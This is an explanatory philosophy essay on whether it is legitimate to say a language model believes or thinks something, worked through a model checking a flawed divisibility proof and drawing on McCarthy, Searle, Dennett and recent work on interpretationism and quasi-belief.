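# When it is legitimate to say that an AI system believes or thinks: the case of a model checking a proof

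## A model checks a proof: the example and the terms

To ascribe a belief is to say that someone or something takes a statement to be true. People constantly ascribe beliefs to one another, fairly often to animals, and in recent years to language models, the neural networks behind assistants such as ChatGPT and Claude. A user who pastes a proof into such an assistant may say that the model "thinks step 2 fails" or "believes the proof is wrong". Philosophers were arguing about whether machines have beliefs well before language models existed, and they do not agree on what a belief is. Much of the disagreement shows up in one small case, a false theorem with a three-line proof.

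The claim is that if 12 divides n², then 12 divides n, where n is a positive whole number. The proof runs:

1. n² = n·n.
2. A number that divides a product divides at least one of its factors.
3. So 12 divides n.

Line 2 is wrong because it relies on a rule that holds for primes, and 12 is not prime. If n = 6, then n² = 36 = 3·12, so 12 divides n² but not n. Both line 2 and the claim are therefore false.

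The same thing happens with any divisor that contains a repeated prime factor. Write the divisor as p²k, with p prime, and take n = pk. Then n² = p²k·k, which is a multiple of the divisor, but n is smaller than the divisor and so cannot be a multiple of it. This gives n = 6 for both 12 = 2²·3 and 18 = 3²·2, since 36 = 3·12 = 2·18.

### What the model does

Suppose a user gives the proof to a model and asks whether it is correct. The task needs no special set-up. The sample prompt in Nous Research's *Proof Verification* is a request to verify a numbered proof that √2 is irrational. For the proof about 12, the model might start by repeating line 2 and adding that the statement needs the divisor to be prime. It might then write that 12 = 3·4, try n = 6, calculate that 36 = 3·12, state that 12 does not divide 6, and end with the word "incorrect". The text before that word is the model's written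 reasoning, also called its chain of thought, and the final word is its verdict.

A language model is a neural network that developers train to predict text and then to answer questions and carry out tasks. It works on tokens, which are words or pieces of words. From all the tokens so far, both the user's and its own, the network computes a probability for every token that could come next. A program uses these probabilities to pick one, adds it to the text and runs the network again. Once the reply contains "prime", that word is part of the input for everything after it, and the model produces "incorrect" by the same procedure. This description does not use the word "belief", and a description of the nerve cells in a mathematician's head would not use it either.

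### Judging the proof and judging the conclusion

If 10 replaces 12 and the three lines otherwise stay the same, the conclusion becomes true. If 10 divides n², then the primes 2 and 5 both divide n², so both divide n, and because they are different primes, their product 10 also divides n. Line 2 is still false, because 10 divides 4·15 = 60 but divides neither 4 nor 15, so the proof is still bad. A checker that only searches for a counterexample to the claim will find none and may pass the proof, while one that infers that the conclusion is false because line 2 is false will reject a true theorem.

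A sound version of the proof is a useful control. In this version, the divisor is 7 and line 2 begins "A prime that divides a product", so every line is correct.

People also find it hard to spot a bad step in an argument whose conclusion is true. Selden and Selden (2003), in *Validations of Proofs Considered as Texts*, showed eight undergraduates four short arguments for the theorem that n is a multiple of 3 whenever n² is. One argument goes from n² = 3x to nn = 3x and then to the conclusion that 3 divides n. The theorem is true, but nothing in the argument supports the last step, and filling the gap would require proving the theorem. At first four students correctly said that this was not a proof, one accepted it and three were unsure. By the end of the interview, after rereading and some prompting from an interviewer who was also their teacher, six rejected it and two accepted it. Eight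 students are too few to estimate how often people make this mistake, but enough to show that it is easy to make. Mathematicians guard against it by habit. Selden and Selden describe a reader who trusts a well-known author's theorem but still goes through the proof as if the theorem were in doubt.

"She believes the proof is wrong" can therefore mean that she believes the claim is false, that line 2 is false, or that the argument does not establish its conclusion. All three are true with 12, but only the last two are true with 10.

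### What people expect of someone who believes the proof is wrong

The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Belief* (2006) defines belief as, roughly, the attitude of taking something to be the case. In this sense, the word implies neither deep conviction nor the hesitation of "I believe so, but check". According to the Open Encyclopedia of Cognitive Science, many philosophers and cognitive scientists distinguish belief from attitudes such as hope and doubt by its role. Evidence typically produces a belief, the person treats its content as settled when she reasons, and it guides what she does.

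If a mathematician has read the proof about 12 and believes it is wrong, people would expect at least the following of her.

1. She says so under other wordings. Whether someone asks "Is this right?", "Does line 3 have a justification?" or "Would you give this full marks?", her answers agree.
2. She does not use the theorem. If a later problem gives her an n² that is a multiple of 12, she does not write n = 12k.
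3. She accepts the weaker result that 6 divides n. Since 12 divides n², the primes 2 and 3 both divide n², hence both divide n, hence 6 does.
4. She finds the same fault when 18 stands in place of 12.
5. She changes her mind for reasons. If someone points out that an earlier line restricted n to multiples of 4, she agrees that 12 does divide n after all, and goes on objecting to line 2. If someone merely repeats "Are you sure?", she may look again, but the repetition alone does not move her.

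Most of these are instances of dispositions that philosophers have long associated with belief. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy mentions the dispositions to assent to a statement, to rely on it in one's plans, to accept the conclusions one sees follow from it, and to show surprise if it turns out false. Some philosophers consider the fifth item especially important. Helton and Flores, whom the encyclopedia cites, argue that nobody can believe something without being able to revise that belief rationally.

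No single item on the list is necessary, though. People with the same belief behave differently when their other beliefs and their wishes differ, which is the standard objection to defining belief by a fixed set of behaviours. A mathematician who thinks a student's proof is wrong may say "nearly there" to spare the student's feelings. A Muscovite in 1937 could believe that Stalin's purges were wrong and never say so. The expectations hold other things being equal, and what counts is how much of the pattern is present. The main theories disagree about whether the pattern is all there is to belief or only the outward sign of some inner state.

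### Thinking, standing belief and knowledge

"Thinks" can mean "believes", as in "she thinks the proof is wrong", or it can name a series of steps that leads to a belief or a decision, as in "she is thinking about the proof". A student in the study by Selden and Selden did both. She read a faulty argument aloud and said she thought it was a proof. After some minutes of discussion, she stopped, concentrated in silence for thirty seconds, and then said she did not think it was a proof. She was thinking during those thirty seconds, and by the end she had a new belief.

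Some of that process may have been hidden from the student herself, since the inference behind a reader's assent can be quick and unconscious. Selden and Selden also distinguish assenting to a line from passively reading it in inner speech. They count passive reading as an error in checking, even when the line is true. A person can say words in her head without judging them. Similarly, the sentence "line 2 needs a prime" in a model's written reasoning may be evidence of a belief, but its presence does not amount to one.

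Beliefs also outlast thoughts. The mathematician still believes that line 2 fails for 12 when she is asleep or thinking about something else. Philosophers call this a standing (or dispositional) belief, and they call it occurrent while she is thinking about it. Some writers also attribute tacit beliefs to her, which are things she has never considered but would grant at once, such as that n = 30 refutes the claim too (900 = 75·12). In a model, the nearest counterpart of the occurrent thought is the sentence in one reply. The counterpart of the standing belief would be whatever in the trained network makes the model give the same correction in any conversation where line 2 comes up.

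Schwitzgebel (2008), in *Acting Contrary to Our Professed Beliefs*, discusses someone who sincerely says that the races are intellectually equal but often acts as if they were not. He argues that her momentary judgement differs from her standing belief, which is in an "in-between" state. A mathematician who rejects line 2 on Monday but relies on it for line 12 in her own work on all the other days of the week would be in a similar position. There may be no good yes-or-no answer to whether she believes line 2, and the same could be true of a model whose replies vary in this way.

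A sleeping person has standing beliefs, so saying that someone believes something does not imply that they are having a conscious experience. However, according to the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's summary of his view, Smithies holds that to believe something is to feel conviction or be disposed to feel it. On that view, a system that could never feel anything would have no beliefs.

Knowledge requires more than belief. On the traditional analysis, knowledge is justified true belief, and most later accounts revise this analysis but still require belief. A student who rejects the proof about 12 because she thinks n² and n·n are different numbers correctly believes that the proof fails, but she does not know it. On most accounts, then, "the model knows that line 2 is false" is a stronger claim than "the model believes it". Belief also comes in degrees, called credences, which are measured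 on a scale from 0 to 1. The mathematician's credence that the claim is false may be close to 1, while her credence that line 2 cannot be repaired is lower.

### Four checkers

A mathematician, a language model, a formal proof checker, and a program that prints "incorrect" for every input would all reject the proof about 12, at least if the model replies as described above.

The printing program is right about 12, 18 and 10, and wrong about the sound version with 7. Nobody would say that it believes anything about the proof, because the proof makes no difference to what it prints.

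The formal checker is harder to dismiss. In Lean, a system for writing mathematics in a fully formal language, users build proofs using commands called tactics, and a small program called the kernel only checks the finished proof object. Rocq, another such system, has the same division, so users have to trust only a small amount of code. Lean's library contains a correct theorem similar to line 2. The theorem, as stated in LeanSearch's *Mathlib.Data.Nat.Prime.Basic*, takes two inputs, a proof that p divides some power of m and a proof that p is prime, and gives "p divides m". Nobody can supply the second input for 12, because 12 is not prime. The library also has the theorem needed to prove the case of 10, which states that the product of two distinct primes divides any number that both of them divide.

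Lean's refusal means less than the mathematician's "wrong", because it shows only that this attempt is not a proof. To prove the claim false, a user has to state that it is false and give n = 6 as a counterexample. If a user declared line 2 as an axiom, the kernel would accept that 12 divides n, since it checks only what follows from the definitions and axioms in force. *Validating a Lean Proof*, in The Lean Language Reference, explains how to list the axioms behind a theorem. It also separates whether a theorem has a valid proof from what its statement means, which people have to judge.

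In informal checking, which Selden and Selden call validation, the reader asks herself questions, recalls definitions, builds small proofs of her own, and often ends up with much more reasoning than the page contains. On what philosophers call the Standard View, an informal proof is correct if someone could, with enough work, turn it into a formal one, so the mathematician's verdict is in effect a verdict on whether a formal proof exists. Weatherall and Wolfson (2026), in *Correctness, Artificial Intelligence, and the Epistemic Value of Mathematical Proof*, think this gets the order of dependence backwards. Logicians designed formal systems to capture reasoning that mathematicians already accepted, and a mathematician's justification seldom comes from a formal proof. Whichever side is right, a mathematician can reject line 2 without a formal proof.

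Reliability does not decide which of the four has beliefs. If it did, Lean would have the best claim and the undergraduates a poor one, yet everyone grants that the undergraduates had beliefs about the arguments, several of them false. Lean lacks most of what is on the list. It cannot answer the same question put in other words, rejecting one proof does not affect how it treats the next, and no argument about line 2 can change the kernel's result. A user may say in passing that Lean "thinks" n is an integer, but she could predict what the program will do just as well from its design. Similarly, according to the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy, most philosophers would not say that an existing chess program literally believes it should bring its queen out early, even if it nearly always does so.

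The language model is the unclear case. It reads the same informal text as the mathematician, and a user can give it the same tests by rewording the question, replacing 12 with 18, asking whether 6 divides n, setting a later problem where the false theorem would be useful, and pushing back with a good argument and then a bad one. A model that rejects the proof for 12 but accepts it for 18 has given the right answer for 12 without showing the wider pattern of behaviour. If a model does show that pattern, theories of belief disagree about whether it believes the proof is wrong. According to the Open Encyclopedia of Cognitive Science, older writers counted thermostats and chess computers as believers only on theories that require little beyond behaviour, or only in a borrowed sense. Language models might also qualify under more demanding theories, if their internal representations are complex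 enough.

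## McCarthy's test: whether the word says the same about the machine as about a person

John McCarthy, a founder of artificial intelligence research, was one of the earlier writers to credit thermostats with beliefs. His *Ascribing Mental Qualities to Machines* (1979) distinguishes between legitimate, useful and required ascriptions. Ascribing a mental quality to a machine is legitimate if it gives the same information about the machine as it would about a person. It is useful if it helps someone understand the machine's structure, its past or future behaviour, or how to repair or improve it. It is required if nobody can do without it. McCarthy doubts that mental words are ever logically required, even for people, but he thinks we may need them, or other words with the same structure, to state briefly what we know about a machine's state.

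McCarthy considers it legitimate to say "The thermostat thinks the room is too cold", but hardly useful, since people understand thermostats well enough without it. He expects ascribing beliefs to be most straightforward for machines of known structure and most useful for machines whose structure people know very incompletely. A language model fits both descriptions, because its developers have every number in the network but often cannot tell from those numbers why it rejected a proof.

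McCarthy says little about what counts as the same information, but he does say that an informative statement must distinguish the machine's present state from its other states, or from the states of other machines. A listener who hears "She believes the proof is wrong" learns what to expect of the mathematician with 18 and in her later work. The same sentence about a model is legitimate to the extent that it supports the same expectations. If the model then accepts the proof for 18, the sentence has misled anyone who took it in its ordinary sense.

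### Why not just read the program?

The hardest case for McCarthy is a program whose complete listing is available, because anyone could in principle work out what it will do by simulating it, without using the word "belief". He gives six reasons for using the word anyway.

1. The listing does not show what state the program is in at a given moment, and beliefs and goals may be the readiest way to express what an observer has found out about that state.
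2. A simulation may be a billion times too slow, or the observer may not know the starting conditions.
3. Ascribing a belief can support a general statement about the program that no finite number of simulations would establish.
4. Beliefs may be easier to understand than code.
5. They are likely to be close to what the designer had in mind. A person can often diagnose a fault as a false belief, and then read only enough of the code to find where the belief sits and how it arose.
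6. The best way to say how two programs differ may be that one believes something the other does not.

Some of these reasons are weaker for a language model. Simulating the model just means running it, which takes seconds. No one designed a structure of beliefs into the network, so a person looking for a fault has no designer's plan to consult. The third reason is just as strong, because one run shows only what the model does with one prompt, while "it thinks that a number dividing a product always divides one of the factors" covers 12, 18, 20 and any rewording.

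We can also still diagnose faults as false beliefs. McCarthy's example is a time-sharing system, which divides one computer among many users. A user complains that the system will not run his program. The system may believe that he does not want to run, has just run, or has used up his quota. A technician can often test these hypotheses while knowing surprisingly little about how the system works internally. Similarly, suppose a model passes the proof about 12. It may believe that line 2 holds for all numbers, or know that line 2 needs a prime but believe that 12 is one. In the first case it should also pass the proof for 18. In the second it should reject that proof unless it also believes that 18 is prime, which a direct question would reveal.

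A programmer can ignore the electric fields in the transistors because the values at the higher level determine what the program does. McCarthy points out that mental descriptions are always incomplete by comparison, even when the lower level determines everything. A model can therefore believe that line 2 is false and still slip occasionally, as a mathematician can.

### Judging a whole set of beliefs

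McCarthy writes B(s, p) to mean that the machine, when in state s, believes the sentence p. B works like a table with a row for every state, a column for every sentence, and a yes or no in each cell. For a language model, s would include the conversation so far, and p might be "line 2 is false". The speaker chooses the language of the sentences, and the machine need not store them in any form. A network could believe that line 2 needs a prime without containing anything resembling that sentence.

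Someone who knows how a particular machine works can write a table of its beliefs. McCarthy calls this a first-order definition, and he thinks no single definition of this kind could cover every machine in every environment. He therefore turns to a second-order definition, in which β(W, M, B) means that B is a good account of belief for machine M in world W. A good table may contain false beliefs, as long as they are the ones people would expect the machine to have.

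The definition applies to the table as a whole. The machine counts as having a particular belief if every reasonably good table includes it. Suppose two tables fit a model's replies equally well. In both, the model believes that line 2 fails for 12, but one gives its reason as 12 not being prime and the other as 12 being even. The model then counts as believing that line 2 fails for 12, but its reason is undetermined until someone tries the proof with 9, which is odd but not prime.

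McCarthy's standards for a good table are deliberately loose. The beliefs should include sufficiently obvious consequences of one another. If a machine believes that 12 divides 36 but does not divide 6, it should also believe that n = 6 refutes the claim. New beliefs should follow at least plausibly from old ones, or come from observation or from what someone tells the machine, and the set should not change too fast. A model that switches between "correct" and "incorrect" every time the user asks "Are you sure?" does badly here.

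The set of beliefs should be as consistent as possible. McCarthy accepts that both people and machines sometimes have inconsistent beliefs, so he looks for areas of consistency, especially among a machine's "purely analytic" beliefs, which presumably include beliefs about divisibility. Beliefs of the form "It would be good if ..." can serve as goals. The machine should do what it believes will achieve these goals, and a table is better if it explains more behaviour in this way. The machine should also believe whatever it asserts, unless the table includes a goal that involves lying.

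Sometimes one will also want to ascribe introspective beliefs to a machine, meaning beliefs about its own state. McCarthy's example is a machine that believes it does not know how to fly to Boston. A proof checker might believe that it has not yet looked at line 3.

Finally, if table B2 contains everything in table B1 and more, but B1 explains the machine's outputs and internal changes just as well, McCarthy prefers B1. A stone therefore gets no beliefs, because an empty table explains its behavior equally well. He also prefers a table that fits a family of machines to one that fits only a single machine.

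### The thermostat

McCarthy uses the thermostat because it is simple enough to make clear what ascribing beliefs involves, and partly to provoke people who regard such talk as sloppy. His thermostat turns the heat on when the room is a degree below the set temperature, turns it off when the room is a degree above, and otherwise leaves it alone. The simplest table gives it three possible beliefs: that the room is too cold, too hot, or OK. Its only goal is that the room should be OK. The beliefs are consistent, come from observation, and lead to action that serves the goal. The thermostat does not reason, and it has no beliefs about itself or even about whether the heat is on.

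The thermostat also has no concept of "too cold". The phrase's structure comes from the speaker's language, and McCarthy sees no need to look for it in the device. The same caution applies to a model that "believes line 2 needs a prime". Before crediting the model with the concept of a prime, one would want to see it use the concept elsewhere, such as by explaining why the proof works for 7 but not for 9.

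The word "believes" adds little to our understanding of a single thermostat. It adds slightly more for thermostats in general, because they measure temperature by different mechanisms but all fit the same description. It can also help with repairs. When McCarthy's house was too hot upstairs, the question was whether the upstairs thermostat wrongly believed that it was cold there, or the furnace thermostat wrongly believed that the water was cold. Neither was mistaken. A stuck valve had prevented a controller from turning off the hot water.

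The distinction between a false belief and a failed action matters for proof checking too. If a grading script records a pass because a length limit cut off the model's reply before the verdict, the script is at fault.

### What the four checkers earn

| Standard | Mathematician | Language model | Lean | Program that prints "incorrect" |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Obvious consequences | Rejects the proof for 18; grants that 6 divides n | Passes if it does the same | Kernel checks the inferences in the finished proof | Draws none |
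| Reasonable change | Responds to arguments more than to repetition | Passes if good arguments move it and bare repetition does not | Accepts a new theorem once it has a proof; cannot weigh an objection | Never changes |
| Consistency | Good, with lapses | Needs testing within a conversation and between conversations | Strict, if the axioms are consistent | Nothing to compare |
| Action towards goals | Withholds marks; avoids the theorem | Passes if it avoids the theorem in a later problem | Blocks the proof and does little else | Same output whatever the input |
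| Introspective beliefs | Can say which lines she has not checked | Can write such sentences; their accuracy needs separate evidence | None of this kind | None |
| Economy | Her behaviour calls for many beliefs | Depends on how much of the pattern it shows | A few will do | None needed |

There is no good reason to say that the printing program, which rejects every proof, has beliefs. Saying that it permanently believes every proof is wrong would at most distinguish it from a program that always prints "correct", and reading the code is a better way to tell the two apart.

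McCarthy's test justifies ascribing roughly the same kind of belief to Lean as to the thermostat. One might say Lean believes that the submitted text does or does not prove the stated theorem, and perhaps that it believes each theorem it has already accepted, since users can rely on those later. A failed proof does not justify saying Lean believes the theorem is false, because the theorem may still be true. *Ascribing Mental Qualities to Machines* also separates believing the laws of logic from merely using them. To believe them, a program needs a language for sentences about sentences and the ability to reason about its own inferences. Lean's kernel applies rules without reasoning about its use of them.

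We can ascribe the full set of beliefs to the mathematician, but which beliefs we can ascribe to the model depends on its behaviour. A single "incorrect" justifies very few, since a table with hardly any beliefs explains it just as well. If the model also rejects the proof for 18 and for 10 and accepts it for 7, that table no longer explains the replies, and we begin to have grounds for adding the belief "line 2 needs a prime". We could have grounds for ascribing this belief to a model without having grounds for ascribing any beliefs about its own checking.

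### Is the account too liberal?

Searle (1980), in *Minds, Brains, and Programs*, quotes McCarthy's remark that even thermostats can have beliefs and treats it as a refutation of the theory behind it. He writes that the study of mind starts from the fact that humans have beliefs while thermostats, telephones and adding machines do not. Real beliefs, in his view, can be strong or weak, nervous or secure, dogmatic or hesitant, and a thermostat is not a candidate for having beliefs of any such kind. He holds that people speak metaphorically when they say a thermostat perceives a change in temperature, because they treat tools as extensions of their own purposes. If the thermostat did have beliefs, he argues, nothing would distinguish minds from livers.

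McCarthy replied in *Comments on Searle's "Minds, Brains and Programs"* (1980) that he had never held that all machines have beliefs, and that telephones, light switches and calculators do not. He thought it useful to ascribe beliefs to a system only when they meet McCarthy's standards and are the best way to express what someone knows about the system. A thermostat sometimes qualifies, as when an adult tells a child that holding a candle under it will fool it into thinking the room is too hot. McCarthy compares thermostats to 0 and 1, which belong in the number system even though nobody would need numbers if sets never had more than one member.

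McCarthy is right that Searle stretched his words, because McCarthy had written about most machines capable of solving problems, and a light switch solves none. His policy of ascribing each mental quality separately also answers Searle's objection about nervous and dogmatic beliefs. A machine can have one quality without the others, and McCarthy declines in advance to answer objections of the form "unless it also does X". But Searle also requires the difference between minds and other things to lie in the things themselves, and McCarthy's phrase "someone's knowledge" makes it depend partly on who is asking. A child may learn something from being told that a thermostat believes the room is cold, when a heating engineer would not. McCarthy could reply that only the word's usefulness varies with the speaker, not its legitimacy, but this would not persuade Searle, who denies that any thermostat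 literally believes anything.

McCarthy's own test raises a further difficulty, which is how much of the information has to be the same. A person who believes that the room is too cold may say so, put on a jumper or ask who opened the window. "The thermostat believes the room is too cold" supports none of these expectations, so the thermostat fails if the information has to be exactly the same. It passes only if it is enough that its state follows the temperature and drives action towards a goal. A speaker who says that the model believes something therefore has to know which of the expectations we would have of a person the word is meant to convey. "It believes the proof is wrong" can be legitimate as a forecast of how the model will grade this proof and its variants, but overstated as a forecast of what it will do with the theorem next week.

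### Is it too vague?

McCarthy concedes that his standards are vague and wants to keep them vague, because "belief" has to cover a family of cases. The vagueness would do harm if very different tables met the standards equally well. He expects this to be rare and compares it to solving a cryptogram, where nobody proves that the solution is the only one, yet two different solutions almost never turn up unless the text is very short. He also argues that if equally good rivals were common, people would notice unresolvable ambiguities in the beliefs they ascribe to their acquaintances, though Schwitzgebel's in-between cases suggest that people do notice some.

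In a letter to the philosopher Daniel Dennett, McCarthy (1986) uses Claude Shannon's work on secrecy to compare interpreting a machine with solving a cryptogram. A second solution to a cryptogram is extremely improbable when the key is substantially shorter than the information in the message. A cipher that replaces each letter of the alphabet with another has 26!, or about 4 × 10²⁶, possible keys. On the usual estimate of how predictable English is, each letter of the message cuts the number of keys that give sensible text by a factor of about nine, so only one key is likely to remain after about 28 letters. McCarthy knew of two cryptograms with double solutions, one of which, a French sentence, has just 30 letters. He thought that rival interpretations of machines arise only where a problem has some symmetry, and that a reasonably elaborate robot would have only one interpretation.

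By this comparison, a model's one-word verdict is a very short message. "Incorrect" fits a belief that the claim is false, a belief that line 2 is false, and a belief that the user is looking for criticism. Asking more questions rules out more of these interpretations, just as a longer message rules out more keys. But this assumes that the key stays the same throughout the message, and with language models it may not. Smith, Chughtai and Nanda (2025) argue in *Difficulties with Evaluating a Deception Detector for AIs* that a prompt can sometimes appear to change what a model believes, so a model that contradicts what it said in another context may be honest both times. They consider claims about the beliefs and goals of current models difficult to establish at best and possibly underdetermined at worst, meaning that all the evidence might fit more than one answer.

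Suppose a prompt says that the course textbook states line 2 for all whole numbers, and the model then passes the proof. One table lists the model as now believing line 2, while another lists it as still believing line 2 is false but grading by the textbook. Further questions may not decide between the tables, since each question also becomes part of the context. Economy favours the second table because the model's beliefs change less from state to state, but that table needs an extra goal to explain the pass. McCarthy notes that beliefs and goals may need to be treated together. *Occam's razor is insufficient to infer the preferences of irrational agents* (2017) describes a similar problem for goals, which is that a preference for simple explanations does not settle what an imperfectly rational agent wants.

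Looking inside the network may also leave more than one answer. In *Everything, Everywhere, All at Once*, Méloux, Portet and colleagues (2025) trained networks on logical functions such as XOR, which gives 1 when exactly one of its two inputs is 1. The networks were small enough for the researchers to list every candidate explanation. Several different parts of a network each reproduced its behaviour perfectly, and more than one algorithm matched its internal states perfectly, even when the researchers intervened on those states. XOR has only four possible input combinations and treats its two inputs alike, so it is the sort of short, symmetrical puzzle for which McCarthy would expect rival explanations. The result shows that access to the internals does not rule out rival explanations, though it does not show that a large language model has equally good rival sets of beliefs.

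McCarthy's expectation is therefore reasonable for beliefs that appear consistently across many contexts, but doubtful for those that shift with the prompt. His rule for single beliefs is to ascribe those that all the good tables share. If a model finds the fault in line 2 under every neutral wording, the rule lets us say that it takes line 2 to be false. The rule doesn't settle what the model believes once the textbook is in the prompt.

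### Good and bad anthropomorphism

McCarthy returned to the subject for general readers in *The Little Thoughts of Thinking Machines* (1983). He thinks anthropomorphism, the ascription of human characteristics to things that are not human, is a good idea when it says something that would be less convenient to say another way. He considers it silly to shout "This terminal hates me!" and hit the machine. But he finds it useful for an electric blanket's instructions to warn that the control will "think" the whole room is hot if it is left on a radiator, and he sees no need for the quotation marks.

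McCarthy's best example is the statement that a dog wants to go out. It is useful because it connects with something the dog did, with particular predictions and with facts about its nerves, and because it corresponds in an informative way to similar statements about people. It is not shorthand for any one of these, and it does not commit the speaker to saying that the dog can form the thought "I want to go out". Informative correspondence is a looser requirement than "the same information", and it suits the thermostat better.

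Mental words become more convenient as the machine becomes more complex. In his notes for the essay, *Notes on article for Psychology Today* (1983), McCarthy planned to make the thermostat more elaborate until it was hard to describe without them. In the essay it becomes a climate controller that knows each family member's preferences and works out compromises. Someone who finds the room uncomfortable might say that the controller is confusing them with Grandpa or has forgotten what they like. A child who could not read the technical appendix could still say, "Tell it Grandpa's not here now."

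"The model thinks line 2 fails because 12 isn't prime" is good anthropomorphism if it also predicts how the model handles 18 and 7, because a description in terms of token probabilities would be far longer and tell the user less. "The model is annoyed by my sloppy proof" is closer to saying that a computer terminal hates its user. *The Little Thoughts of Thinking Machines* warns that people easily fool themselves when they want to believe something. Language models make this easier. *Anthropomorphism in the age of Large Language Models* (2026) explains that people ordinarily read language as an expression of someone's beliefs and emotions, so fluent output strongly invites the same reading, though this doesn't make every psychological attribution to a machine mistaken. McCarthy's standard about assertions hardly matters for a thermostat, which produces no sentences. But a model may write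 "I think line 2 fails" and, two lines later, "Sorry, I should have been more careful." Applied alone, the standard would count both sentences as beliefs, so the other standards are needed to decide which of them to count.

*Deflating Deflationism* (2025) treats ascribing mental states as the appropriate default response to something that appears to have a mind, though evidence can defeat the ascription. McCarthy readily ascribes some mental qualities to simple machines but wants to be conservative about each particular one. On the default view, we can already say "it believes the proof is wrong" after a single "incorrect", while by McCarthy's economy standard it is better to wait for the proof about 18.

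## Belief as a pattern that predicts behaviour

McCarthy asked when it is informative to say that a machine believes something. Interpretationism is an account of what it is to have a belief. On this view, a system has whatever beliefs best explain and predict its behaviour on the assumption that it is roughly rational, and nothing else has to be true of it. So a model believes that line 2 needs a prime if attributing that belief to it predicts enough of what it does.

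The most influential version comes from Daniel Dennett, the philosopher who received McCarthy's letter about cryptograms. *True Believers* (Dennett, 1981) begins with two opposing views. On the first, asking whether someone has a belief is like asking whether she has a virus, a fact inside her about which outsiders make educated guesses. On the second, it is like asking whether she has style or talent, where the answer depends on what one is interested in. Dennett draws on both views and holds that belief is perfectly objective, but that an observer can detect it only by using a certain strategy of prediction, and can confirm it only by seeing how well the strategy works.

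### Three ways to predict the next answer

Someone taking Dennett's physical stance predicts what a thing will do from its physical make-up and the laws of physics. For a model checking the proof about 12, that would mean following electric charges through the chips of a data centre. In principle this would predict every word of the reply, but in practice nobody could do it.

When we take the design stance, we ignore the physical details and assume that a thing works as its makers intended. We can predict when an alarm clock will ring without knowing whether a spring or a battery drives it. This stance is nearly enough to predict what Lean will do, but it is less useful for a language model. Developers trained the network to answer questions, so the reply will probably be fluent and end with a verdict, and if they also trained it to get mathematics right, the verdict should be "incorrect".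 We can't predict from the design which line the model will object to, or what kind of mistake it will make if it fails.

An observer who takes the intentional stance treats the system as a rational agent, works out what it ought to believe and want given its situation and purpose, and predicts that it will act on those beliefs to pursue its goals. The model has been asked to check the proof, so it should want to judge it correctly. It has the three lines in its input, and it met the rule about primes many times in training, so it should believe that the rule holds for primes and that 12 is not one. The observer therefore expects the model to answer "incorrect" and object to line 2. If the user changes line 2 to "A prime that divides a product divides at least one of its factors" but leaves 12 in the claim, line 2 becomes true, and the mistake is now in line 3, which applies the rule to a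 number that is not prime. The observer, attributing the same beliefs to the model, now expects it to object to line 3 instead.

Dennett's rule of thumb is to credit a system with believing all the truths that bear on its interests and that its experience has made available. The observer also begins by assuming that the system is perfectly rational, and weakens that assumption as the evidence requires. False beliefs need a special explanation, which usually starts from true ones. Suppose a student's handwritten proof is about 12, but the user types 7 by mistake, with the corrected line 2, and the model says that the student deserves full marks. Its true belief about the typed text has led it to a false belief about the student's work.

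Dennett holds that anything whose behaviour is "reliably and voluminously predictable" in this way is a believer in the fullest sense. There must be many correct predictions, because even astrologers get some right.

### Why the pattern might be real

McCarthy argued that a belief also covers prompts that nobody has tried, in answer to the objection that beliefs may be only a convenience for people who have not run the model yet. Dennett answers a similar doubt in a passage reprinted in *The intentional stance*, where a Martian charts the physical path of everything that happens and an Earthling predicts the outcome from people's beliefs and desires. The Earthling's success would amaze the Martian, because many different physical paths lead to the same outcome and the Martian does not know what they have in common.

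According to the philosopher McAllister, Dennett saw in *Real Patterns* (1991) that some patterns are spurious, and proposed two marks of a real one: it extends to new cases, and it gives an economical description.

The proof illustrates both. In the version whose line 2 is about primes, with divisors from 2 to 100, the proof is sound for the 25 primes and unsound for the other 74 numbers. The conclusion is true for 60 of the 99 divisors. These are the primes and 35 others, such as 10, in which no prime factor repeats. An observer who asks the model about both the proof and the conclusion for every divisor collects 198 answers. If all of them are correct, she could write out the whole list, or she could say that the model believes the proof needs a prime, believes the conclusion needs a divisor without a repeated prime factor, and can factorise small numbers.

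That description is far shorter than the list and also covers numbers not on it. It predicts that the model will accept the proof for 101, call the proof for 102 = 2·3·17 a bad argument for a true conclusion, and reject both proof and conclusion for 108 = 2²·3³. If the model gets some answers wrong, the observer has to add exceptions. Once the exceptions are as long as the list, she gains nothing by mentioning beliefs. Millhouse (2021) proposes a stricter test of the same kind, on which a physical system instantiates a pattern well if a short program can carry out the interpretation.

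*Are Language Models More Like Libraries or Like Librarians?* (2024) describes interpretationism as a trade-off between simplicity and accuracy about what would have happened in other circumstances. One can explain why someone bought a coffee by saying she wanted one and thought buying it was the best way to get it. An explanation in terms of her cells would be vastly more complicated, and the gain in accuracy would be too small to justify the added complexity.

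Simon Goldstein and Harvey Lederman (2025) apply the view to ChatGPT. *Beliefs and Behavior in Language Models* (Smolin and Wilder, 2026) quotes their definition: a system has particular beliefs and desires if and only if the hypothesis that it is rational and has them predicts its actions sufficiently well. The definition covers beliefs and desires together, which McCarthy thought might be necessary. It does not specify how good the predictions have to be.

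A related view, dispositionalism, identifies a belief with a set of tendencies to act, and on some versions also to think and feel. In *AI Wellbeing*, Goldstein and Kirk-Giannini (2025) point out that interpretationism and the versions that leave out feeling both require very little of a system's internal structure. Their main example is a simulated town whose inhabitants are programs that combine a language model with a written memory. One inhabitant, whose description included the goal of planning a Valentine's Day party, invited every resident and asked what activities they would like. Goldstein and Kirk-Giannini argue that without the goal, little would connect the day's conversations or explain why a party came about.

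### Quasi-belief

Interpretationism is controversial. *On and Contra Chalmers on LLM Interlocutors* (Congdon, 2025) quotes the philosopher David Chalmers as saying that most philosophers do not think such behaviour is enough for belief. Chalmers therefore keeps the interpretationist's definition but calls the state it defines a "quasi-belief". A system has a quasi-belief that line 2 is false if its behaviour is interpretable, under an appropriate scheme, as that of a system that believes line 2 is false. *How Should We Interpret Large Language Models?* (DeVita) quotes a rough definition of "interpretable", on which the interpretation makes sense of the behaviour and helps to predict more of it in a wide range of cases.

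So when we say that the model quasi-believes line 2 is false, we are making a claim about its behaviour, and that claim can be wrong. Chalmers thinks quasi-beliefs can explain some of what beliefs explain. If a model quasi-believes that n = 6 is the most helpful thing to mention, and quasi-desires to be as helpful as it can, then other things being equal it will mention n = 6. The term "quasi-belief" leaves open whether the model has a genuine belief, or any mental state at all.

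Researchers find this useful because many practical questions do not depend on what a belief really is. A programmer may want to know whether a model thinks it is writing code for Linux or Windows, which can need different library calls. If a colleague objects that models have no beliefs, the programmer can ask what the model quasi-believes and continue working.

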